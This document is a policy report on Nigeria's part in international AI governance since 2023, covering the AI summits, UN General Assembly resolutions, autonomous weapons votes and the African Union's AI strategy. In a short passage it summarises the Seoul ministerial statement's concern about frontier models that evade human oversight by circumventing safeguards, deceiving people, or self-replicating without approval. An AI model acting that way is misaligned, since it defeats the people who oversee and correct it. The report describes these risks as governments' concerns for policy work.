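# Nigeria's position in international AI governance since the Bletchley Declaration

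## Nigeria at the AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Nigeria has taken part in the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023, when it joined 27 other countries and the European Union (EU) in the Bletchley Declaration on the safety of advanced AI. It has since endorsed texts at the AI summits in Seoul and Paris, sponsored resolutions at the United Nations, worked on AI through the African Union and made AI partnerships with several other governments. The summit texts are all non-binding declarations of shared intentions and carry no penalties.

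### Who speaks for Nigeria

The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy ("the ministry") leads on AI policy. Its minister, Bosun Tijani, spoke for Nigeria at Bletchley and still held the post on 3 November 2026 (Jeremiah, 2026, *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive*). The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), which the government founded in 2020, handles AI research and capacity-building, which means gaining the skills, data, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Nigeria's diplomats represent it at the United Nations.

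About 120 experts drafted Nigeria's national AI strategy at a workshop in April 2024, according to NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story* (2026). Tijani announced the strategy's launch in Lagos a year later, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (2025), and the ministry published the text in September 2025. In March 2026, Emenike wrote in *Tijani* (2026) that the National Assembly would give final approval within weeks. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026), which has information up to July 2026, records no such approval. It describes the strategy as non-binding and reports several pending AI bills but no AI law in force.

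A newer body, the National AI Trust, is still taking shape. The cabinet approved the trust of ten experts and ministers in February 2025, and Tijani launched his vision for it sixteen months later, according to *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust* (Whitehead, 2026).

### Bletchley, November 2023

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries there agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It mainly concerns frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some dangerous specialised systems. The countries expected harm to come either from deliberate misuse or from a loss of control over systems that depart from human intent. They were most worried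 about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They assigned a particularly strong responsibility for safety to the developers of frontier models, and Nigeria has no such developer.

Other parts of the text are more relevant to Nigeria. The countries welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and close the development gap. They also accepted that governments may classify risks and design policies according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This wide allowance let Nigeria join without promising to pass a law or set up a testing body.

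Sources differ on whether Nigeria "signed" the declaration. The official text carries no signatures and ends with a list of "countries represented", a phrase that also heads the list in the UK government's press release. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called the declaration an agreement "signed by attendees from across the globe" in a British statement printed in Arise News' *28 Countries Agree To Safe and Responsible Development of Frontier AI*. The Nigerian press also wrote of signing, for instance in Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'*, as do Buza and Taha. The difference has no practical effect because the text has no legal force, but the official record supports nothing stronger than "endorsed".

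Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda were the only African states on the list. In his speech at the summit, which Condia quoted, Tijani called AI a historic opportunity for global development and said it had to be developed safely, ethically and inclusively. In the British statement, he said policymakers had a duty to ensure that Nigeria "can participate and mainstream value creation from AI". He also wanted to work with "long-standing allies to deepen our capacity and knowledge". He did not mention weapons, loss of control or catastrophe in any of these remarks. Tijani treated safety as a condition on a project aimed at growth, whereas the declaration is mostly about frontier risk. His priorities have changed little since. In the speech that Jeremiah reported three years later, Tijani listed five foundations for benefiting from AI: connectivity, computing and data infrastructure, data, skills and research,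 and policy and institutions.

The main African criticism of the summits centres on this difference of emphasis. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) argue that African perspectives have had little influence on the global debate about AI safety. They fear that powerful states, by concentrating on technical issues, will overlook social and economic harms to which Africa is more exposed. These include election deepfakes, dependence on foreign cloud companies, job losses and government surveillance. As one example, they cite a 2022 press report that the Nigerian government had sought back-end access to Twitter to delete posts. The Bletchley Declaration does cover bias, privacy and deceptive content, but only in a single paragraph, so it is fairer to criticise it for giving such harms too little weight than for leaving them out.

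The same researchers still want African governments to take part. They reason that frontier models create risks everywhere, and that the science of measuring and reducing those risks is young enough for African expertise to influence it. There are some signs that Nigeria has benefited from attending. According to Buza and Taha, the national strategy cites the Bletchley Declaration, and Nigeria joined a partly British-funded partnership on AI for development at the time of the summit.

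Nigeria also gained a seat on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The panel has nominees from the 30 nations that Britain invited to Bletchley, and from the UN, the EU and the OECD group of mostly rich countries. They advise Bengio on the report's content and promote its findings at home. The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report*, in its list of July 2025, includes nominees from Kenya and Rwanda and names Olubunmi Ajala, technical adviser to Tijani, as Nigeria's. NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) also lists Ajala as the agency's national director, so Nigeria's seat belongs to an official who is central to its AI policy.

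Olubayo Adekanmbi, who heads the non-profit Data Science Nigeria, also took part in the advisory process, according to NCAIR's April 2026 compilation. Ajala is the only Nigerian on the British list. NCAIR does not specify the edition of the report, so its entry does not establish who advised on the 2026 edition. Ajala and Adekanmbi also led the work on the compilation, so it is weak evidence of their influence. There is no public record of what either of them advised or whether Bengio's team changed anything as a result.

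### Seoul, May 2024

The AI Seoul Summit produced two government texts, and Nigeria joined only the second. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Nigeria was among them, again with Kenya and Rwanda. Buza and Taha write that Nigeria adopted a "Declaration" at Seoul, but the commitments they describe are those in the ministerial statement.

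The ministerial statement is more specific about danger than the Bletchley text. The ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. They also saw a severe risk in models that could evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without human approval. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without countermeasures. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK government press release, describes this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared thresholds.

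Some of these commitments hardly apply to Nigeria. The ministers agreed to promote outside evaluation of dangerous models developed in their own jurisdictions, which in practice concerns the United States and a few other countries. But they also recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their countries, which does apply to Nigeria. In a Google and Ipsos survey that NCAIR cites, 88% of Nigerian adults reported using AI chatbots, compared with a global average of 62%.

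Little legislation has followed. Bills to create a national AI commission and an AI regulator were still before the National Assembly in July 2026. The international part of the plan also missed the date the ministers had set, as the statement from the Paris summit contains no thresholds. No state had any means of holding another to that date, which supports the objection that such texts bind no one.

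The ministers also planned to share testing methods and data through their "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Nigeria does not appear to have one. Segun and colleagues found none in Africa in August 2025, and the Nigerian bodies Buza and Taha describe a year later are NCAIR, the National AI Trust and a planned expert group on ethics. AI Safety Nigeria, which helped produce their survey, runs fellowships and workshops and is not a state body.

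Kenya, but not Nigeria, was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. If Segun and colleagues are right that Africa had no such institute, a country could join the network without one, as Kenya did. NCAIR could also have taken part in the exchanges planned at Seoul, because the wording included "other relevant institutions".

This text did address African concerns. The ministers committed to capacity-building, encouraged developing countries to join shared work and recognised a need for testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. Segun and colleagues have proposed an African AI safety institute with benchmark tests in more than 25 African languages, which would help put the last point into practice. Testing in African languages is probably the part of safety testing to which Nigeria can contribute most, as its government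 has backed a language model that works in Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo.

### Paris, February 2025

By the third summit, the agenda had moved closer to the issues Tijani raised at Bletchley. The statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), held in Paris on 10 and 11 February, lists access to AI first among its priorities, as a way to reduce digital divides. The signatories stressed the urgent need to help developing countries build AI capacity and acknowledged the African Union's AI strategy among existing international efforts. Safety takes up one short paragraph, in which they commended the work at Bletchley and Seoul and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information.

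Nigeria signed the Paris statement, as did 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not. Buza and Taha put the number of countries and bodies that adopted the statement at over 100, but that figure matches the number of countries with participants at the summit. Seven African states signed, compared with three at Bletchley. It is therefore harder to argue that African priorities are marginal in the Paris statement than in the Bletchley text. The Bletchley text's other weakness remains, because the signatories attached no sums or deadlines to their promises about capacity.

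Nigeria went further than most signatories by joining nine other countries in adopting a charter on public interest AI, meaning AI data, tools and models built for shared public benefit. The others were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Slovenia and Switzerland, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted*. The ten called for openness, accessible high-quality data, privacy protection and smaller, more local models that use fewer resources. They relied on existing frameworks for accountability, so the charter created no new supervisor. Nigeria's language model, N-ATLAS, fits these aims well. NCAIR describes it as open-source and built to reflect the country's languages, but does not connect it with the charter, and a government interested in local languages would have had reason to build it without the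 charter.

The charter had a funding counterpart, a partnership called Current AI, which launched at the summit with $400 million for public datasets, open tools and ways of auditing AI. Current AI's launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists Nigeria as one of nine "country partners", which are the charter's countries except India. The "core partners", listed separately, are the French government, Google, Salesforce and several philanthropic bodies, including the MacArthur and Ford foundations. Other governments also contributed, but the announcement does not name them or give a sum for Nigeria. On this evidence, Nigeria gave the partnership political support, but it is unknown whether it also gave money.

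There is no sign yet of what Nigeria has received in return. NCAIR's compilation, published fourteen months after the launch, lists funding from Google, Meta, the Gates Foundation and the EU, but no Current AI project. The closest entry is a grant from the AI Collaborative, one of Current AI's core partners, to the Nigeria AI Collective, a network of Nigerian research and civil society groups. NCAIR does not present this grant as Current AI's work.

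### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, the first held in the Global South. Before the summit, India's High Commissioner in Abuja, Abhishek Singh, told Nigerians that it would have strong implications for their country and would address data sovereignty, job disruption and the digital divide, as Ogbaje reported for the News Agency of Nigeria. In *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), published after the summit, the education company DeepLearning.AI described a decisive shift in focus from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits.

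The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) focuses on affordable access to AI, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth, with a short passage on secure and trusted systems. It does not contain the words "frontier" or "risk". The endorsing countries mostly "take note" of platforms and guidelines, which they repeatedly call voluntary or non-binding.

Nigeria, whose minister had been making the case for development since 2023, is not among the endorsers. At the end of May 2026, India's published list had 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Twelve African states are on it: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. The United States and the United Kingdom, which did not sign the Paris statement, are also on it. Buza and Taha, using information from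 July 2026, say Nigeria joined the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts but do not mention New Delhi, which suggests that it had not joined late.

Neither government appears to have publicly explained Nigeria's absence from the list. That absence does not show that Nigerian officials stayed away from the summit. Ghana and Uganda are also missing from the list, yet ITWeb Africa's *Global South wins hearts at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported delegates from both countries in New Delhi. There is no comparable report of an official Nigerian delegation. The government would have had good reason to publicise a ministerial visit, but the only entry on the summit in NCAIR's compilation, a government publication, is about a meeting and a pavilion that the Nigeria AI Collective organised.

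MediaCareerNG's *Nigeria Signals Strategic AI Ambition at Global Summit* (2026) describes a Nigerian delegation at the summit supported by the Collective, the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate, a philanthropic funder that had put $1.5 million into launching the Collective. The delegates exhibited Nigerian tools, including one that transcribes speech in local languages. Adekanmbi told the outlet that "we came together as a nation". The Collective works closely with the ministry, and Tijani announced the national strategy at one of its events, but the Collective has no authority to endorse a declaration for Nigeria. Some delegates used the summit to call for more effort at home. Yetunde Anibaba of Lagos Business School warned that without a coherent approach Nigeria could become known for "fragmented investments", and asked for a national commitment involving government, industry, universities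 and civil society.

The declaration's text gives little sign that Nigeria lost anything by not endorsing it. It placed no duty on the countries that did endorse it, and they described its main platform on trustworthy AI as one that "all can access". Those who see the summits as empty could fairly cite this. The opposing argument is that Nigeria lost standing, since Kenya and Rwanda, which entered the process with it at Bletchley, are listed on all four summit texts and Nigeria on only three.

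### The Paris Call, November 2026

A smaller group of six countries and ten companies returned to the subject of safety on 9 November 2026, when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have AI systems tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web, in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026), named France and Canada among the six countries. There is no confirmation that Nigeria signed.

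## Nigeria's positions on AI at the United Nations

All 193 UN member states have a vote in the General Assembly, whereas host governments chose who attended the AI summits. Like the summit declarations, the Assembly's resolutions on AI are non-binding, but they give firmer evidence of what a government did because the UN publishes each resolution's sponsors and, when a state asks for a recorded vote, how every member voted.

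### The two resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, on 21 March 2024 and another, 78/311, on 1 July. The United States led the March resolution and China the July one. No state asked for a vote on either, so there are no individual votes to consult. The best guide to Nigeria's attitude is therefore the list of co-sponsors, the states that put their names to a draft at the outset or later.

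Nigeria was a late sponsor of an American text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The UN library's entry lists 55 states that tabled it, ten of them African, including Kenya, Morocco and South Africa. Nigeria appears only among the additional sponsors, along with China and India.

Nigeria backed the Chinese text sooner than the American one. It was one of 28 states, half of them African, that introduced the UN General Assembly resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The United States, the United Kingdom and Kenya joined later, as did Rwanda, which did not sponsor the American text.

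The two resolutions overlap a good deal. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called them complementary and described the American one as "more general", according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. In March the Assembly called on countries to protect personal data, safeguard human rights and monitor AI for potential risks. It also accepted that AI governance was still evolving and needed more discussion.

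The July resolution is about what poorer countries need to build and use AI. The UN General Assembly encouraged richer states to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", train workers and set up joint laboratories. It encouraged developing countries to use UN help in preparing national AI strategies; Nigeria had held its own drafting workshop two months earlier. The Assembly also wanted governments to take account of multiple languages in the training data of large language models, an aim that Nigeria's N-ATLAS model serves. The resolution expressly excluded military AI.

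The weak point is funding, because the Assembly urged more financing but named no sum or deadline, and it asked the Secretary-General to report "within existing resources" on developing countries' difficulties. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that a few countries and companies control computing power, data and expertise, which lets them shape the rules that others must follow. According to figures it cites, China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%, so the two main sponsors of these resolutions are also the states with the most to share. The paper recommends more capacity-building, which supports what Nigeria asked for, but its analysis casts doubt on whether a voluntary text can deliver it.

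Nigeria's early support for China's July resolution suggests that capacity-building was a priority, which fits what Tijani said at Bletchley, but it is weak evidence of anything more, including siding with China. The United States and China sponsored each other's resolutions, and the American one ended with 123 co-sponsors and the Chinese one with over 140. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were early sponsors of both, so early support for one did not mean holding back from the other.

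In the July text, the Assembly called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Fu told reporters that American plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI and computer chips did not foster such an environment. Nigeria, which has AI ties with both China and the United States, signed on to the text, as the United States eventually did. Signing on did not mean that either country accepted Fu's interpretation of the clause.

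### The Global Digital Compact

In the July resolution, Nigeria and its fellow sponsors also looked forward to discussions of capacity-building in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that was still under negotiation. Sweden and Zambia steered the negotiations. African governments had meanwhile agreed an African Digital Compact. World leaders adopted the UN agreement at the Summit of the Future in New York on 22 September 2024, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future.

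The Compact committed governments to creating an independent scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on AI governance within the UN. Governments also promised partnerships on capacity-building and asked the Secretary-General to develop ways to fund it voluntarily. The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI had proposed the panel. According to Minkara (2026), its members spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussions and concluded that the discussions needed a scientific foundation.

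Russia proposed a late amendment to the Pact stating that the UN should not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Nigeria probably voted for the motion, since its regional group had put it forward. This is only an inference from membership, and Sudan, which belongs to the same group, voted against.

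### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The Assembly created the Compact's two AI bodies on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and publishes an annual assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other interested parties that receives the panel's reports, and where governments discuss how to respond to the evidence.

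On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members for three years. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (UN Regional Information Centre, 2026). The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour. Paraguay joined the United States in opposition, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Nigeria therefore either voted in favour or was one of the 72 members that cast no vote.

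Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc of developing countries that includes Nigeria. Its representative regretted the call for a vote and wanted international frameworks to guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. Nigeria's own view may have differed in emphasis from the bloc's. Paraguay and Tunisia, also G77 members, did not vote with the majority.

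Rita Orji, a Nigerian-Canadian professor of computer science at Dalhousie University in Canada, is one of the panel's 40 members. She studies human-centred AI, digital health and technologies designed to influence behaviour. The selectors had more than 2,600 candidates, according to *Nigerian-Canadian professor Rita Orji appointed to United Nations independent scientific panel* (Abraham, 2026). The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies helped review the candidates.

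Orji does not represent Nigeria on the UN panel, since members serve in a personal capacity, according to both Abraham and the European Union's statement to the Assembly. Abraham counts Orji as one of the panel's two Canadians. The Nigerian government is not bound by Orji's views on AI risk and has no right to dictate them. By contrast, Olubunmi Ajala sits on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report as the government's nominee.

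The appointment may still be useful to Nigeria. Abraham argues that harms from AI often spread fastest where regulation and consumer protection are still catching up, and that ordinary systems in health, finance and employment cause much of the damage. A panel member who has worked on such systems for underserved communities could include those harms in the evidence that governments discuss. Okolo and Raji, however, describe a brain drain in which researchers move from poorer countries to richer ones, weakening AI development at home. The appointment of a Nigerian-Canadian scientist does not show that research institutions in Nigeria have gained influence over the panel.

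Governments state their official positions at the Global Dialogue, which El Salvador and Estonia co-chair. Its first meeting was due in Geneva in July 2026, with the panel's first annual report on the agenda. It is unconfirmed whether Nigeria made a national statement there.

### Autonomous weapons and military AI

The resolutions on civilian AI did not cover weapons, which the Assembly handles mainly through its First Committee, on disarmament. Its main concern about military AI has been autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Nigeria's votes on this subject are easier to establish than its views.

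| Date | Text or meeting | Result (for–against–abstaining) | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | Resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons | 152–4–11 | In favour |
| 2 December 2024 | Resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | In favour |
| 12–13 May 2025 | UN consultations on autonomous weapons | No vote | Spoke in three sessions |
| 24 October 2025 | First Committee debate on conventional weapons | No vote | Spoke about small arms, not AI |
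| 2025 session | Military AI text, First Committee stage | 163–5–5 | Vote unconfirmed |
| 1 December 2025 | Resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Vote unconfirmed |
| 5 September 2026 | Text defining autonomous weapons | Agreement by 128 countries | Participation unconfirmed |

The two confirmed votes come from the official roll calls for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The total for December 2025 comes from the library entry for the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The committee figure on military AI comes from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record of the session by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Nigeria probably supported both 2025 texts, given the large majorities, but the totals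 don't show how each country voted.

Voting for these three resolutions did not commit a government to supporting a binding treaty. In 2023 the Assembly stressed that the problem was urgent and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), as its title suggests, treated negotiations as a goal still to be achieved after the 2024 vote. In 2025 the Assembly went a little further and called on the states meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Conventional Weapons to finish the elements of a possible agreement, "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

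It is not clear what Nigeria wants on that point. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the speakers at the consultations in New York in May 2025. Nigeria's delegate spoke after a briefing on the Geneva talks and in the sessions on security and technology, but is not listed for the legal, humanitarian or ethical sessions. Nigeria's participation shows interest in the subject, but the list does not show which side it took.

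Five months later, Nigeria addressed the First Committee about the illicit trade in small arms, which fuels terrorism, organised crime and armed violence, but did not mention AI or autonomous weapons. In the Permanent Mission of Nigeria to the United Nations' *Statement by Nigeria* (2025), the diplomat Mahmud Mohammed Lawal called for states to transfer such arms only to governments and authorised bodies, and recalled that Nigeria was the first African country to sign and ratify the Arms Trade Treaty. The Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons raises a similar concern, warning of "proliferation, including to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". A government fighting armed groups has reason to care about that danger with both kinds of weapon.

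The groups Nigeria belongs to have been more explicit. Lawal aligned Nigeria with the statements of the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, and the Movement has called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. This alignment is stronger evidence of Nigeria's position than membership alone, because Nigeria's delegate chose to declare it, but weaker evidence than a national statement on the subject.

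At a conference in Freetown in April 2024, members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), to which Nigeria belongs, also called for a binding instrument. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) lists ECOWAS among the groups that sent their views to the Secretary-General that year. Of the 58 submissions from states and groups of states, 35 clearly supported negotiating a binding instrument, and 47 supported prohibitions or regulations of some kind. West African governments were divided in the Assembly's vote of December 2023, when Nigeria voted for the resolution, Mali opposed it and Niger abstained. All three supported the 2024 resolution.

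Together, the group positions make it more likely than not that Nigeria would accept a binding treaty, but they do not show what terms it would want, such as a ban on weapons that target people or a legal requirement of human control.

Military AI covers more than autonomous weapons. In the 2025 resolution, states agreed to work nationally and internationally on its opportunities and dangers, and authorised a three-day meeting in 2026. The United States voted for a similar resolution in 2024 but against this one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In this vote, as in the one on the scientific panel, the American government was trying to limit the UN's role in AI, while most developing countries wanted to extend it.

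On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed a text defining autonomous weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. AFP does not name the 128 countries. It quotes Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, which identified the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations, and Brazil, Ireland and Norway as leading the effort to start them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticised the final report as "significantly watered down", but counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Governments were to decide in November whether to begin negotiations.

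### UNESCO's readiness assessment

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, works on AI separately from the Assembly. Its member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. UNESCO uses readiness assessments to examine whether a country has the laws, institutions, research, economy and infrastructure to put that recommendation into practice.

Nigeria launched its readiness assessment in June 2026. Whitehead (2026) reported in *Nigeria Ranks Best in Africa for AI Governance, Government Says* that the federal government used the occasion to announce that the country ranked best in Africa for AI governance, citing a significant climb. The ranking was the government's own claim, not a finding by UNESCO. A readiness assessment is meant to find gaps in one country's arrangements, not to compare that country with its neighbours.

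Nigeria has no AI law, which gives some reason for caution. According to Okolo and Raji, four AI bills, combined into one package, passed their second reading in the House of Representatives on 3 December 2024. Okolo and Raji examined one of the bills closely. It would require AI systems to respect privacy, fairness and human rights, make developers and users accountable for the consequences, and provide for risk assessments and penalties. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it does not sort systems into levels of risk, and Okolo and Raji conclude that it lacks comprehensive legal requirements and technical specifications.

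The government's claim could still be true. Okolo and Raji say dedicated AI legislation is at an early stage across Africa, and count only about 13 African countries with an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. Nigeria is one of them, so it could lead the continent without having passed an AI law.

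## Nigeria and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

The African Union (AU), whose 55 member states include Nigeria, has had a shared AI strategy since July 2024. There is no evidence that Nigeria took a leading part in drafting it.

### How the AU made the strategy

African technology ministers asked for a working group on AI in 2019, according to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). They approved an outline in November 2023, and the AU's Executive Council then told the AU Commission, the union's secretariat, to produce a full strategy quickly. The Commission coordinated the drafting and held online consultations in April 2024. The working group, regional blocs and UN agencies advised it, and UNESCO gave technical support.

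More than 130 ministers and experts met online from 11 to 13 June 2024, and the ministers endorsed the strategy unanimously, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The Executive Council then endorsed it in Accra on 18 and 19 July.

The strategy has five focus areas: using AI for development, reducing its risks, building capabilities such as computing and skills, cooperating within Africa and abroad, and attracting investment. The main text adds governance as a sixth. The AU's timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, covering 2025 and 2026, governments were to write national strategies, create governance frameworks, raise money and train people. A review is due in 2027, and the main projects are to start in 2028.

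The AU cannot enforce this timetable, and governments that do nothing face no penalty. It gave member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying out the strategy, and planned to track their progress with a readiness index and a public dashboard. One argument for this approach is that member states differ so widely in electricity, connectivity and skills that many could not have met uniform duties. The AU cited these differences as its reason for tailoring its support to each country.

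### Nigeria's part in the drafting

The Continental AI Strategy mentions Nigeria only twice, among six countries that had drafted data strategies and among ten that had taken significant steps towards an AI policy. Another six countries already had stand-alone AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal.

On the available evidence, Nigeria had no distinct role in the strategy beyond being one of the AU's 55 member states. There is no known record of a Nigerian minister speaking at the June meeting or of written comments from the Nigerian government. Lesotho's minister, Nthati Moorosi, chaired the ministers' committee. The AU thanked eleven members of its working group by name but did not give their nationalities, so there may have been a Nigerian among them. Nigerian officials may also have joined the consultations of April 2024, the same month as Nigeria's own drafting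 workshop.

ECOWAS had one named contributor, Marie Nde Sene. The AU wanted regional blocs like ECOWAS to encourage governments and companies to finance AI. It is unconfirmed what ECOWAS has since done about civilian AI, or whether Nigeria has pressed it to do more.

### The African Digital Compact

At the June meeting, the ministers also endorsed the African Digital Compact, a common African position on digital technology. They intended the compact and the AI strategy to be Africa's contribution to the Global Digital Compact, which the UN adopted that September. Amani Abou-Zeid, then the AU's infrastructure and energy commissioner, said the African compact would help the continent become an innovator and producer in the digital economy as well as a consumer.

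The ministers stressed capacity-building, knowledge transfer and a larger African role in digital governance. Moorosi also raised AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. She wanted the world to take account of Africa's needs and circumstances when working on it.

The UN agreement includes partnerships on capacity-building. Other developing countries also wanted these, so it is hard to tell how much difference the African text made. The AU's announcement of that text does not mention any Nigerian contribution.

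### Borrowed ideas and AI safety

Critics of the Continental AI Strategy argue that it borrows too much from other regions and has too little on safety. The AU pointed to the EU's AI Act and to Canadian and British policy as examples of good practice in regulation, and it took its list of digital, political and physical threats from a British government paper on frontier AI. The danger is that African governments will copy rules meant for countries with larger AI industries and better-funded regulators.

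The Continental AI Strategy's basic definition of safety is close to ordinary information security: intruders cannot get into a system, data does not leak, and any breach is found and contained quickly. The strategy sets no thresholds for dangerous models and mentions existential risk in passing, in a recommendation on Africa's role in global debates.

The case for the strategy is that it starts from African conditions, and its first guiding principle is "local first". It includes a category of risks to African values, such as foreign influence on elections and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. The strategy proposes a regional ethics board to review new large-scale AI systems, a centre of excellence on AI safety and an annual safety conference. It also warns that military AI could escalate a conflict by wrongly predicting one.

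These proposals address part of the criticism about safety, but only if the AU carries them out. Africa still had no AI safety institute a year after the AU adopted the strategy, according to Segun and colleagues. The criticism about borrowing foreign rules seems weaker, because governments can adapt them to local needs, and the AU told governments to consult widely when designing their own strategies.

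### How Nigeria's strategy compares

The August 2024 draft of Nigeria's national AI strategy, which NCAIR later finalised, identifies four main factors in assessing AI risk: accuracy, bias, transparency and governance. It also discusses trade-offs, such as privacy against the state's need for data. This analysis is narrower than the AU's, which also covers disinformation, cultural heritage and armed conflict. According to Buza and Taha, Nigeria's strategy draws on UNESCO's ethics recommendation and the US AI Risk Management Framework.

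Africa has about 18% of the world's people but 1.8% of its large data centres. The AU proposed regional data pools and shared computing platforms, and wanted African governments and companies to provide most of the investment to secure "sovereign AI capabilities".

Nigeria's drafters planned mainly at the national level. To reduce dependence on foreign technology, they wanted national high-performance computing centres, tax breaks for investors and a preference for locally made AI hardware and software. Computing clusters would take less than half their power from the national grid. But the drafters also took guidance from a Google report that recommends "100% adoption of cloud-first policies", which could make Nigeria more dependent on foreign cloud companies.

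The AU proposed an advisory board and an ethics board for the continent. It also wanted independent national bodies that could enforce standards and give people redress. The OECD (2026) reports that Nigeria's published strategy includes an ethics expert group and a regulator, and that the National AI Trust is meant to raise resources, provide oversight and guide AI development. Two ministers are to sit on the trust, so it would lack the independence from government that the AU wanted for national oversight bodies.

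Nigeria's AI strategy does not appear to cite the continental strategy. The 2024 draft discusses Nigerian laws and the AI plans of Italy, Japan and the Nordic-Baltic countries, and quotes an AU agency's estimate of AI's effect on African growth, but does not mention the AU strategy in those passages. The AU strategy is also absent from the later entries in the published version's reference list. The drafters consulted nearly all the sources in those entries on 13 June 2024, the day the AU meeting ended. NCAIR lists about 150 contributors, including staff of UNESCO, Google, Microsoft and Huawei, but no AU or ECOWAS institution. Any similarity between the strategies may therefore owe more to common sources, such as UNESCO, than to direct influence.

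### Nigeria's first-phase tasks

Nigeria has done some of what the AU asked governments to do by the end of 2026. It published a national strategy in September 2025, and its 3MTT programme aims to train three million people in digital skills. NCAIR also lists six Nigerian language models and 12 billion naira of federal funding for research clusters on the digital economy. The governance framework is less complete because Nigeria has no AI law.

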